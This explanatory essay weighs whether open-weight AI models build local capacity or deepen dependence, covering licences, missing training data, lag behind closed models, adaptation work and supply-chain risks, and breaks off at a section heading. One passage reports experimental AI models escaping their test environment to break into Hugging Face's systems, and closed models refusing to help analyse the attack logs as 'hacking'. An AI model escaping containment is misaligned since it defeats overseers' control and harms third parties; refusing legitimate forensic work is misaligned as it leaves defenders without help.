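# Do open-weight AI models build local capacity or deepen dependence?

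## What an open-weight release gives a country

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Chinese firms release most of the strongest open-weight models, and American firms and France's Mistral release others. Developers in nearly every other country, rich or poor, build on these models because few of them could pay to develop a leading model themselves. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

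People disagree about how open-weight models affect the countries that receive them. Some expect local engineers to learn by taking the models apart and adapting them. Others see a new reliance on a handful of firms and on two states, the United States and China. Still others think the result depends on the engineers, computing power and institutions a country already has. The dispute depends on what "capacity" and "dependence" mean, and both terms stay vague until it is clear what a download includes and how much work remains after it.

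### What is in the download, and what is missing

An open-weight download consists almost entirely of numbers, called weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, a ranking by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. The developer usually also includes code to run the model, some documentation and a licence.

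In *Open Language Models*, a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, Lambert (2026) separates permissive licences, which let anyone use, change and sell the model, from custom ones that add conditions. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models have permissive licences, but a company that sells access to Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark Open needs a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million. Google's terms for its early Gemma models allowed it to restrict use remotely, though Gemma 4 has a permissive licence. Courts have hardly tested such clauses, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that developers can enforce them. But a public hospital or a state-owned telecoms company cannot ignore a contract the way an anonymous user can, so licence conditions still constrain governments.

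Training data is the part of a model that a country is least likely to get. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open-source software, asks for. Careful writers therefore call these models open-weight and reserve "open source" for releases that include more. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* goes further, claiming that weights alone do not give people the access they need to use, study, share and modify a system. This seems too strong about modification, since people modify bare weights every day, but it is right about study. A linguist who wants to know why a model handles Hausa badly cannot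 look up how much Hausa was in its training data.

An open-weight release also does not include the staff's experience of which training runs failed, what the warning signs were, and when to stop and restart. Meta published a little of this knowledge in 2022 in the logbook of its OPT model. A release does not provide computing power either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the US has 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else.

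*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Waterloo in Canada, gives a precise way to identify what an open-weight release leaves out. It represents training as a graph in which the points are artefacts, such as a body of text or a set of weights, and the arrows are computations. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, leads from a corpus to a set of weights. Fine-tuning leads from those weights and a smaller, chosen dataset to new weights. The paper counts a model as "fully open and sovereign" only if every point and arrow upstream of it is public. A national model built on someone else's open weights normally fails this test, however much local work went into the fine-tuning data, because the pretraining corpus and the computation that turned it into weights are private. The paper does accept familiar public datasets as starting points,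 including one that Microsoft annotated, because "sovereign" here means that the model can be rebuilt, wherever its ingredients come from.

A few models, including Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolLM from Hugging Face, come with their weights, data and code. Bengio and colleagues lay out seven grades of access between fully closed and fully open, but in practice a country that wants to build something mostly chooses among a fully open model, an open-weight model and an API, which gives access to a model over the network while its owner keeps the weights.

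| | API access | Open weights | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it | On the owner's terms, for as long as the owner offers it | On any machine that is large enough, with sensitive data kept at home | As with open weights |
| Changing it | Only through whatever fine-tuning the owner offers | Any further training, including training that strips out safeguards | The same, plus changes to the original recipe |
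| Studying it | Inputs and outputs | The numbers themselves | The numbers, and the text and code behind them |
| Rebuilding it | No | No | Yes, given enough computing power |
| Fixing flaws | The owner fixes the model for everyone at once | Each user has to install the fix | Each user has to install the fix |

### Who releases the models, and how far they trail

In November 2026, models from nine Chinese developers held the first twelve places in Artificial Analysis' ranking of large open-weight models. The developers were Moonshot AI, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, InclusionAI, Xiaomi, Alibaba, StepFun and MiniMax. American releases include Meta's Muse Spark Open, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1. *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models, lists scores of 46 for Kimi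 K3.1 Pro, 31 for Inkling 2 Small and 26 for the French model Mistral Large 4.

Usage also leans toward Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla found that eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight, and that Chinese firms had built seven of those eight. The count covers only OpenRouter's traffic, but downloads show a similar pattern. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in February 2026 as the most downloaded family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with 942 million downloads against 476 million, according to the trade publication UC Today.

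*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of how far open models trail the best closed ones. It takes an open model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4). A country that keeps using the same downloaded model also falls a day further behind each day.

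Three months is a low estimate of how far open models lag. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of about half a year on hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train towards a test they can see, deliberately or not.

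The lag also depends on whose models a government will accept. A government that rules out Chinese models on security grounds faces a lag of about six months instead of three. The tests that Artificial Analysis lists beside its ranking lean towards coding, physics, spreadsheets and legal work, so a ministry in Phnom Penh can learn little from them about how well a model handles Khmer.

### From download to working service

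Suppose a health ministry wants a system that answers nurses' questions in a language that the big developers have neglected. Its team first chooses a base model, an existing model to build on. For this it needs people who can read benchmark results sceptically and understand a licence. If the base model can barely process the language, the team continues its pretraining on a large body of general text. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model gets a little better at predicting each next word. This takes skill in collecting and cleaning the text, and in keeping many processors running for a long time without damaging the model's existing abilities.

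Fine-tuning needs far less data, in this case perhaps a few thousand nurses' questions with good answers. It needs clinicians who can write those answers as much as it needs programmers. A variant called adapter training (often called LoRA) takes much less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added numbers.

Then the team has to evaluate the result by systematically testing what the model can do and how it behaves. A good tester writes questions that were not in the model's training data, knows how many are needed for a fair verdict, and can recognise a dangerous answer about a child's dose in the language the nurses speak. The team also has to add safeguards, which include training the model to refuse some requests, filters, monitoring, and perhaps a guard model, which is a separate model that checks questions and answers against a safety policy.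 This work requires people who are good at breaking systems and who know the local law and how people do harm locally. The ministry cannot simply rely on the base model's protections, because fine-tuning can accidentally weaken them.

The remaining work is inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. Systems engineers do this work for as long as the service operates, and they keep it available when thousands of nurses log on at eight in the morning.

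In Mozilla's survey, more developers reported trouble running models than adapting them. Of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing as an obstacle, 24% named maintenance and updates, and 23% named deployment and hosting, while only 18% named fine-tuning. Evaluating or comparing models was also an obstacle for 18%, but the share was 26% in South America and 14% in Western Europe and Israel. The regional breakdown has no column for Africa, so these figures are a poor guide to many of the countries with the least existing capacity.

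### Capacity and dependence

Local capacity is the ability of people and institutions in a country to do AI work themselves. It has five levels, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest. The first is using, where local staff run a model that somebody else made and build services around it. The second is adapting a model through fine-tuning or continued pretraining. The third is evaluating, which means that people in the country can test a model, their own or a foreign one, and trust the results. The fourth is safeguarding, which means that they can keep a model from causing harm once the public uses it. The fifth is training a model from scratch, without anyone else's weights. A country doesn't have to develop these abilities in order. A university with no large computers can become good at evaluation, and a company can adapt a model that nobody in the country knows how to test.

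An open-weight release helps with some of these levels more than others. It immediately provides the raw material for using and adapting a model, and it allows deeper testing and safeguarding than an API does. It offers little help with training a model from scratch beyond what the developer chose to document.

That top level covers a wide range. Lin and colleagues reached it with a handful of processors, but for a reranker, a model that re-sorts search results by how well each document fits the query. Their reranker was competitive with ones that other researchers had built on open weights. They state that general reasoning and coding are outside their scope. So a small team in a rich country can own a narrow tool from end to end, but that is still a long way from owning a general assistant of Kimi's class.

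Dependence is how much a country would lose, and for how long, if a foreign supplier stopped or changed its terms. Hugging Face, where developers typically publish open models, holds more than 3 million of them and has 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the chipmaker's announcement that it had agreed to buy the site. A country whose developers download everything from there relies on it heavily, but losing the site would be only a nuisance if they kept local copies of the few dozen models they use. Losing access to advanced chips would do more lasting harm, because few firms make them and a new supplier would take years to build up.

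Open weights make a country less dependent on its supplier, but not fully independent. A supplier cannot recall a copy stored on a local disk, but it can stop providing fixes and new versions. It also decides when to release the weights. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about new models, noted at the time that Moonshot had put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own API first and only promised the weights. For reasons like these, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, advise governments to map their dependencies at each layer, from minerals and chips up to applications. They consider complete independence out of reach for almost any country, so it is a poor standard for judging open weights.

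The health ministry shows how capacity and dependence can rise together. Before the project it had no AI system, so the closure of a Chinese supplier would not have affected it. Two years later its engineers can fine-tune a model, its nurses can test one, and every clinic in the country uses the resulting system. But that system is built on a Chinese base model and runs on servers from the same supplier, so the country now has something to lose if the supplier closes. CSET describes real arrangements with the same supply chain. Zhipu AI, the firm behind the GLM models, markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, which consists of Chinese models on hardware at the customer's own site. CSET names Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya as countries that can host AI locally this way but still depend on Chinese technology.

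A country that uses a model more widely has more to lose if the supplier withdraws, and skilled people help it recover sooner. If the ministry lost its supplier and had to switch to a different base model, its adapter would be useless, because an adapter works only with the weights it was made for. But the ministry would still have the nurses' questions and answers, the tests and the people who wrote them, and with these it could start again on a model from Mistral or Amazon. A ministry that had bought the same service ready-made would have to look for another seller.

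## The case that open weights build local capacity

People who favour open weights see them as a way for latecomers to take part in AI on their own terms. In *Openness in AI development* (2026), Franco Giandana Gigena, a lawyer in Argentina who works for the digital-rights group Access Now, calls openness a path to long-term independence and points to projects through which it can give people more control over AI. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone where there is no signal. He doubts that anyone could have rented such models.

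The argument behind these hopes has four premises:

1. Weights permit work that an API does not.
2. Starting from a finished model costs far less than training one.
3. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy.
4. People learn by doing the work.

If all four claims hold, a country's engineers are free to work on a model, can afford to, keep what they make and end up more skilled than they began. The claims about access, cost and recall have decent evidence behind them. The claim about learning has the least evidence, and if it is false, the country gets a useful model but no new capacity.

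### Work that needs the weights

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for CSET, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined how researchers use open models. They chose eight model families, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral from France and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. They searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly works for papers that named one of the eight in the title or abstract. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most-cited papers, excluding any with fewer than two citations.

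This gave them 557 papers, including a few duplicates. After excluding papers that only mentioned or prompted a model, they had 258, published between 2019 and 2024, in which the research required the weights. For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers on closed models, 137 of which used one. From these papers they identified eight kinds of use. Five require the weights, two mostly require them, and one, prompting, does not.

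| Use | What the researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset | 67% | In a limited form |
| Examination | Study the model's internal workings | 27% | In a limited form |
| Compression | Shrink the model so that it needs less memory and computing | 27% | No |
| Modification | Make other changes, such as letting it handle longer texts | 16% | No |
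| Continued pretraining | Train it further on a large body of general text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a language model to an image model | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular machines | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the outputs | Not counted | Yes |

Some of this work is just what a recipient country might want. Researchers at Cairo University joined an image model to a language model to help radiologists write reports on chest X-rays. A team in Singapore found the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral that matter most for safety and edited them, which made the models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards). Another group compressed a multilingual version of Llama 3 enough to run on a phone.

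API users have much less freedom to adapt a model than users of open weights do. In June 2025 OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Miller and colleagues thought more flexible than its rivals, accepted at most 512 megabytes of data unless a user asked for more. It offered three training methods and a few settings. Miller and colleagues searched for papers that had fine-tuned a closed model and found only eight.

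The premise holds, though it depends on commercial choices as well as technology. Developers could provide much more access through their APIs, but Miller and colleagues think developers hold back to protect their intellectual property and revenue. Users can also achieve a lot with prompting alone. For example, a team can use an API to test how well a foreign model answers in Khmer and to generate training data.

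The study cannot establish who does this work outside the US and China. Authors at American organisations contributed to 65% of the papers and authors in China to 38%. The shares were 6% each for Britain and Canada, 5% for Singapore and 4% for Switzerland. Only about one paper in ten had no author in either the US or China. The sampling explains some of this, because it favours much-cited work in English. It would miss a Hausa model that only one other paper had cited, and anything that a ministry or company did not publish. The study therefore provides no evidence that engineers in Lagos or Hanoi are adapting models, and only weak evidence that they are not.

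The models were also small by today's standards. Most had between 7 and 70 billion weights, so a researcher could run one on a single graphics processor or a small cluster. The largest open-weight models now have more than a trillion.

### A cheaper start

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) argues that open models lower the barrier to entry because developing countries can adapt them to local needs without high licensing fees. A World Bank factsheet on the report adds that these countries need not reinvent "foundational technologies". High-income countries have 17% of the world's people and produce 87% of notable AI models, so most other countries have no model of their own to start from. About half of the 308 notable models released between 2022 and June 2025 have open weights, so these countries have many to choose from.

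For a ministry in a low-income country, the realistic alternative to an open-weight model is paying for an API, not spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a leading model. Using open weights costs far less than training, but the difference in cost from an API is much smaller. The World Bank warns that fine-tuning takes substantial expertise and good data, that development and support are expensive, and that some licences bring hidden costs. Suppliers of closed models provide technical support and updates, and can get a country with few resources started quickly. The Bank's objections to closed models are high prices, limited customisation and reliance on an outside provider.

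*The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies* (Hermansen and Sandberg, 2025) cites a survey in which 83% of respondents in Asia-Pacific, and 62% in the US and Canada, agreed that open-source AI costs less than proprietary AI. These are opinions, and the gap between the regions could reflect different wages, uses or expectations. A comparison of actual bills, including salaries and electricity, would be more useful.

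A free model also doesn't reduce the cost of collecting missing training data. About 19% of the world's people speak English, but in April 2024 English accounted for 56% of the open datasets on Hugging Face. Venture capitalists had put $32 billion into the training-data industry by 2023, and only 6% of it went to countries outside the US, the EU, Britain, China and India. The World Bank says that datasets for some small languages may never repay their cost, and it expects translation to remain the most feasible option for regions with little text. Some Indian systems already translate a question into English and the answer back, which adds errors and loses nuance. That method works just as well with a closed model, so speakers of the smallest languages may gain the least from being able to start with a free one.

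### A copy nobody can take back

Hrant Kostanyan, in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), compares using an API to renting a model, and holding the weights to owning it. Those who hold the weights can keep using the model when a provider changes its terms.

Providers of closed models change their services while people are using them. While Miller and colleagues were working on their study, OpenAI updated its fine-tuning service twice and cut the data limit from one gigabyte to 512 megabytes. It also added training methods, which helped users, but they had no control over either change. When a developer retires an old version of a closed model, nobody can repeat the research that relied on it.

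Kostanyan also describes a case from July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the logs of the attack, but the models refused because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Whoever holds a model's weights has some control over what it refuses to do, which matters to a country whose laws and emergencies the supplier never considered. But Hugging Face has many AI engineers, and a provincial hospital under attack might not have had a second model ready or anyone who could run it.

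Kostanyan has an interest in the question as an employee of Reflection, an AI developer that signed an open letter in favour of open weights that July. In the letter, on Microsoft's website (2026), the signatories warn that premature restrictions on open models could drive innovation overseas, though most recipient countries would welcome that. The signatories also ask policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, so even companies that campaign for open weights evidently think that people need more than the weights themselves.

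Nobody can recall released weights, but that is true of dangerous models too. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with minimal effort, and that nobody can then undo the risk. A permanent copy also becomes less useful as it falls behind newer models. Kostanyan seems to accept that owning a copy is not enough, because the article advises economies to create their own open-weight models.

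### Whether people learn

Hermansen and Gerosa (2025) write in *The Value of AI for Africa, the Middle East, and Türkiye* that open-source AI provides "free, hands-on training environments". This is plausible, because someone who fine-tunes a model on their own machine has to choose the data, work out why runs fail and try again. An API hides much of this process. Miller and colleagues quote a team that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the American bar exam and could not properly interpret the settings it was changing, because OpenAI's documentation and API gave it too little information.

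Evidence that people learn this way is thin. Hermansen and Gerosa report that the number of open-source developers has grown by 50% in Nigeria, 40% in Kenya and 30% in South Africa, but these figures do not measure what those developers can do. They also point to Masakhane, a community that has released 49 sets of translation results in more than 30 African languages. This is better evidence because anyone can inspect the results. But Masakhane's releases go back to 2019, four years before Llama 2, so its early members got started without today's open-weight models.

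Hermansen and Sandberg held discussions with more than 100 experts from the Asia-Pacific region. They acknowledge that the economic benefits of open-source AI there "have not been as well studied", and they extrapolate from open-source software. The analogy is weak for learning. A student can read a database's source code to see why it behaves as it does, but would learn little from reading a model's weights, which may be seven billion numbers. To learn from weights, a student has to run experiments on them, which requires processors. Hermansen and Gerosa cite a Zindi Africa figure that only 1% of datascientists have access to graphics processors. They see smaller open models as part of the answer, which is reasonable, but the figure is hard to reconcile with their claim that any nation can develop AI tools whatever its finances.

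Both studies come from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, and both had an outside sponsor, probably Meta. Hermansen and Sandberg say they left out China, Hong Kong and Russia because Meta's open-source technologies are not available there, which would be a strange reason if Meta had not commissioned the work. Meta benefits when governments adopt its open-weight models. That is a reason to give the surveys less weight, though it doesn't make their findings false. Most of their questions were about whether open source saved organisations money or helped them innovate, and an organisation can answer yes to both even if its staff learned nothing new.

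A team that saves money by downloading a finished model gets no practice at pretraining. In the CSET sample, eight times as many papers involved fine-tuning as continued pretraining. Miller and colleagues suspect that many researchers lack the data and computing power for continued pretraining. Engineers who only work with downloaded models may become very good at adapting them without learning how to build one, though adapting models is probably the more useful skill for most countries. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) argues that adopting open models eases shortages of money and capacity, but that access alone does not bring knowledge or the ability to replace a supplier.

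An experiment could test the premise that people learn by working with open weights. A funder could give ten university teams open weights and processors, and give ten similar teams API credit worth the same amount. A year later, it would give every team an unfamiliar base model and a language they had not worked on. Outside examiners would mark the results, including whether each team noticed what its own fine-tuning had broken. If the teams with the weights did clearly better, that would be good evidence for the premise.

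A cheaper method is to follow the same people over several years, as economists have done with firms that import machinery. Miller and colleagues published their list of papers and their notes on each, so someone could check whether authors outside the US and China who began with fine-tuning went on to harder work, and whether other researchers adopted their methods. In a health ministry, signs of growing capacity would be a second project that needs fewer outside contractors than the first, a successful move to a different base model, and staff who can train their own replacements. If the ministry needs the same foreign contractor every time it changes the model, its staff have probably not learned much.

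## The case that open weights deepen dependence

Critics of open weights expect many recipient countries to keep relying on foreign expertise. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, warns that a state without people who can modify or audit open technology risks "passive dependency" on it.

Critics argue that the developer of an open-weight model alone decides what to share, when, and on what licence, and that once the weights are free, control moves to whatever the developer does not share, above all chips, cloud services and training data. In their view, recipients get good at adapting models but never learn to make them, while the free foreign models take users and money from local developers who might have learned to do so. They conclude that the country runs more of its services on foreign models each year without becoming any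 better able to replace them.

### Who decides on a release

Grace Chege, a scholar at the ILINA Program (Initiative for Longtermism in Africa), argues in *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* (Brookings, February 2025) that African AI safety researchers depend on developers who control which parts of a model are shared and with whom. Developers can also change their minds, as OpenAI and later Mistral did. One of Chege's colleagues met with scepticism when asking for access to models. Governments can also restrict access. Chege's main example is the AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation of January 2025 that required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted 18 allies, none of them African. In *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, a 2025 Brookings webinar, Chege added that African countries could suffer for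 siding with the wrong AI partner.

The example was weaker than it looked. The rule covered only the most advanced closed models and left open-weight models alone, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. The US Commerce Department never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it, but a year later the rule was still legally in effect, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also tightened controls on chips.

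Chege also uses "open-access" for every kind of model sharing, including APIs. Anyone can download Qwen without asking permission, so sceptical gatekeepers are mostly a problem with more restricted kinds of access.

Chege's argument works better for future models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta published Llama's weights through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. There is now an open version. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes a March 2024 interview in which Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, said that anyone with a leading model would very likely be irrational to open it, but that laggards might. Moonshot now gives away its best model, but by Yang's reasoning it might stop if it took the lead.

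Defenders of open weights can reply that if Moonshot stopped releasing models, a country could turn to Alibaba, Mistral or Amazon. Kotasthane and colleagues find five separate motives behind China's releases, including prestige, cheap training and demand for Chinese cloud services, and they think the strategy could survive the loss of any one of them. This answers the worry about a single firm well, but it answers the worry about a state less well, because all the Chinese developers answer to the same government. American policy could matter as well. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats open weights as a hedge against losing access to closed American models, and notes that the hedge would weaken if Washington also regulated which Chinese models its allies may use.

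### Chips, clouds and training data

The best-known argument that control moves elsewhere when models are open comes from David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West, in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They grant that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a model. But building and running an AI system also requires data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and a few large companies control most of these, so they conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power. Openness can even help those companies, because what developers make with a framework created by Google or Meta fits easily into that company's products.

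Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) makes a similar argument about China, comparing open weights to the subsidised network equipment that Chinese firms sold to poorer countries. In 2006 the telecoms company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. With AI, the weights are free and the supplier earns its money from related products such as chips and cloud computing. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" that was a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, but retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that the company benefits from open models because they increase demand for training and inference, which Alibaba Cloud sells.

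It is hard to run the largest models without renting AI processors. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for running Kimi K3, as *Sovereign by necessity?* reports, and few ministries own that many.

Qwen's weights are not tied to Alibaba's cloud. A ministry that falls out with Alibaba can move the same files to an American host or a local one, or use a smaller model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions free tools, such as Ollama and LM Studio, that run compressed models on consumer hardware. Sharma accepts much of this. Porting a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and Sharma calls today's dependency "shallow" because a ministry can retrain on an American model next quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues agree, and they do not count Qwen's popularity as lock-in, even though about 40% of new language models that people adapt and publish on Hugging Face start from it. They would call it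 lock-in only if the cost of rewriting software, retraining models and moving to other machines kept customers in place even after the free model had gone.

The critics are right about who has control. But API users also depend on foreign chips and clouds, and usually have less choice among them. Open weights add to that dependence mainly by bringing in users who would otherwise have had no AI. Missing training data is a harder problem, because switching hosts does not provide it. Lin and colleagues point out that even when retraining removes a known fault, such as a model's denial of the Tiananmen Square massacre, nobody can be sure the model has no others.

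### Adapting without learning to make

The third premise has two parts: that adapting a model ties people to it, and that it does not teach them to build one.

Xu and colleagues study this dependence in a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, a developer sets a licence fee and decides how much to share. A second company, the deployer, adapts the model for its own users and gains experience that makes the same family of models cheaper to adapt next time. In the second period, a rival developer's model becomes available, and the deployer chooses whether to switch. Anything the first developer published, such as tools and documentation, makes the rival's model easier to adopt, but the deployer's experience makes it cheaper to stay.

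The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience is worth. If it is worth little, the developer shares everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later. If it is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but shares less, to make leaving harder. If it is worth a great deal, the developer cuts the fee and shares more again, because the customer's own experience is now the main reason it stays. Critics suspect Chinese firms of something close to this last case, offering a model that is cheap, fairly open and hard to leave.

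The result changes if the deployer can apply its experience to the rival's model, because the first developer then finds it harder to keep the customer. The health ministry's questions and tests would carry over, but its engineers' knowledge of one model's quirks would be of little use. Xu and colleagues' model is theoretical, so it cannot show how much of a real team's skill would transfer, but it suggests that it would be sensible for governments to ask this before they fund an adaptation project.

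Developers who start by adapting others' models can go on to make their own. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's open models. Chinese labs now lead in open weights. The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee compares them to a study group because each lab builds on the others' public releases.

China is an unusual recipient, though. Kotasthane and colleagues put its state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 at more than $150 billion, and provincial governments there cover 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model. China also had hundreds of competing developers. Its success shows that people who borrow a model can still learn to make one, but it is much weaker evidence that a country with two AI labs and no such budget could do the same.

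### Do free models crowd out local ones?

Developers who train a model from scratch have difficulty recovering the cost when a foreign company gives away a similar one. Martens (2025), in *How DeepSeek has changed artificial intelligence and what it means for Europe*, argued that investing in large language models becomes riskier as price competition increases. The Next Web (2026) describes American companies with good but not outstanding models as under pressure from both free Chinese models and the famous labs. A developer in Jakarta or Warsaw would face the same pressure with less money. In India, companies are switching to Chinese models to save money, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Kotasthane and colleagues cite, and one investor said that start-ups were cutting their costs by "an order of magnitude". These savings help the start-ups but make it harder for anyone to sell them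 an Indian model.

Local developers could lose engineers as well as customers. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, sees a risk that European talent will end up improving Chinese systems.

All this is plausible, but there seems to be no direct evidence that it has happened. No published study appears to have compared local developers' funding or users before and after a strong free model became available.

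The indirect evidence points mildly the other way. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that after R1 came out in January 2025, people used both open and closed models more, and demand for computing power did not fall. Many customers kept paying several times the price of an open model, partly because some need a supplier they can hold accountable, which a local company could be. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, eight months after R1. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) attributes its European backing to concern about relying on closed models from a few suppliers.

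Neither finding settles much for poorer countries. Small developers can lose market share even as the market grows, and a start-up in Nairobi cannot count on the kind of investors who backed Mistral. But crowding out matters most in countries such as France and India, which have their own developers to lose. In a country with no developer of large models, a free model is more likely to give local companies something to build on.

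Free models became good at some languages earlier than at others, so a researcher could check whether funding for local developers working in those languages also fell earlier.

### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a country would do without open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* assumes that it would often have to use a foreign API. On that view, the local choice is usually between running a limited model on ordinary servers and sending data abroad, so restricting open weights would deepen the dependence that critics worry about and encourage people to use AI through unofficial channels. Open weights compare well with a foreign API because a downloaded copy keeps working after the supplier leaves.

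Cost favours open-weight models less when somebody else pays for the API. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million in grants, usage credits and technical support to health, education and economic programmes, largely in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) suggests that such gifts may add a new form of dependence, and recommends that donors also pay for independent evaluation and for tests that work with any model and outlast any one provider.

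Compared with having no AI at all, using an open-weight model deepens dependence almost by definition, since a country without a system has no supplier to lose. But that alone is a weak reason to go without one. A country that imports its vaccines depends on their makers, and few people would call that a reason not to vaccinate.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a third alternative, a European model. It argues that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The EU's public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and the centre wants some of that money to go to European open-weight developers. It admits that Mistral's models trail the leaders by 6 to 12 months and cost more per token (the small chunks of text that providers charge for).

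The centre's phrase makes the two dependencies sound more alike than they are, since nobody in China can switch off a model on a European server. Still, the EU could pay for an alternative, a choice Laos does not have, so by relying on Qwen it gives up some of the chance to build its own industry. For most low-income countries, the fairest comparison is with the API, which makes the argument that open weights deepen dependence look considerably weaker than it does for the EU.

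### Where the two cases part

Even with the same comparison in mind, the two sides would still disagree about five matters of fact:

- Does adapting a model teach harder skills? If people who start with fine-tuning go on to evaluate and train models, dependence may be a stage that a country passes through. If they mainly learn the habits of one model family, Xu and colleagues' lock-in is the more likely result.
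- Who can afford to adapt? United Nations University's *Open Source AI and the Choice Before Us* stresses that open systems come without continuing licence fees. Chege replies that processors, electricity and internet access are out of reach for many African developers even when the model is free.
- What have recipient countries built so far? Models that people use, and that local teams maintain, would count for more than launch announcements.
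- Can recipients make the models safe? Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that countries unable to test imported AI depend on evidence produced elsewhere. If so, a country could own its copy of a model and still have to take a foreigner's word for how it behaves.
- How secure is the supply? Sharma thinks countries depend less on the weights they have than on the next release. How much that matters depends on how quickly they could switch to another supplier, and on how long an ageing model stays good enough for the work.

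## What earlier technology transfers show about learning

Nobody has yet followed engineers in recipient countries for long enough to see whether adapting open-weight models teaches them harder skills. But economists have followed steelworks, textile mills and foreign-owned factories for decades, and some of their studies separate the arrival of a technology from the arrival of knowledge about it. This research mostly supports the view that open-weight models can either build local capacity or deepen dependence, depending on what a country already has and what it does to add to it.

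Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of United Nations University, expects countries with access to AI to divide into those that mainly adopt foreign systems and those that can develop their own. He thinks open models help a country move from the first group to the second only if it also invests in education, research, digital infrastructure and governance. The claim is so general that it is hard to dispute or to use. A finance minister would want to know which of these to fund first, how much is enough, and whether a country that starts with very little can reach the second group at all.

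### Learning builds on what people already know

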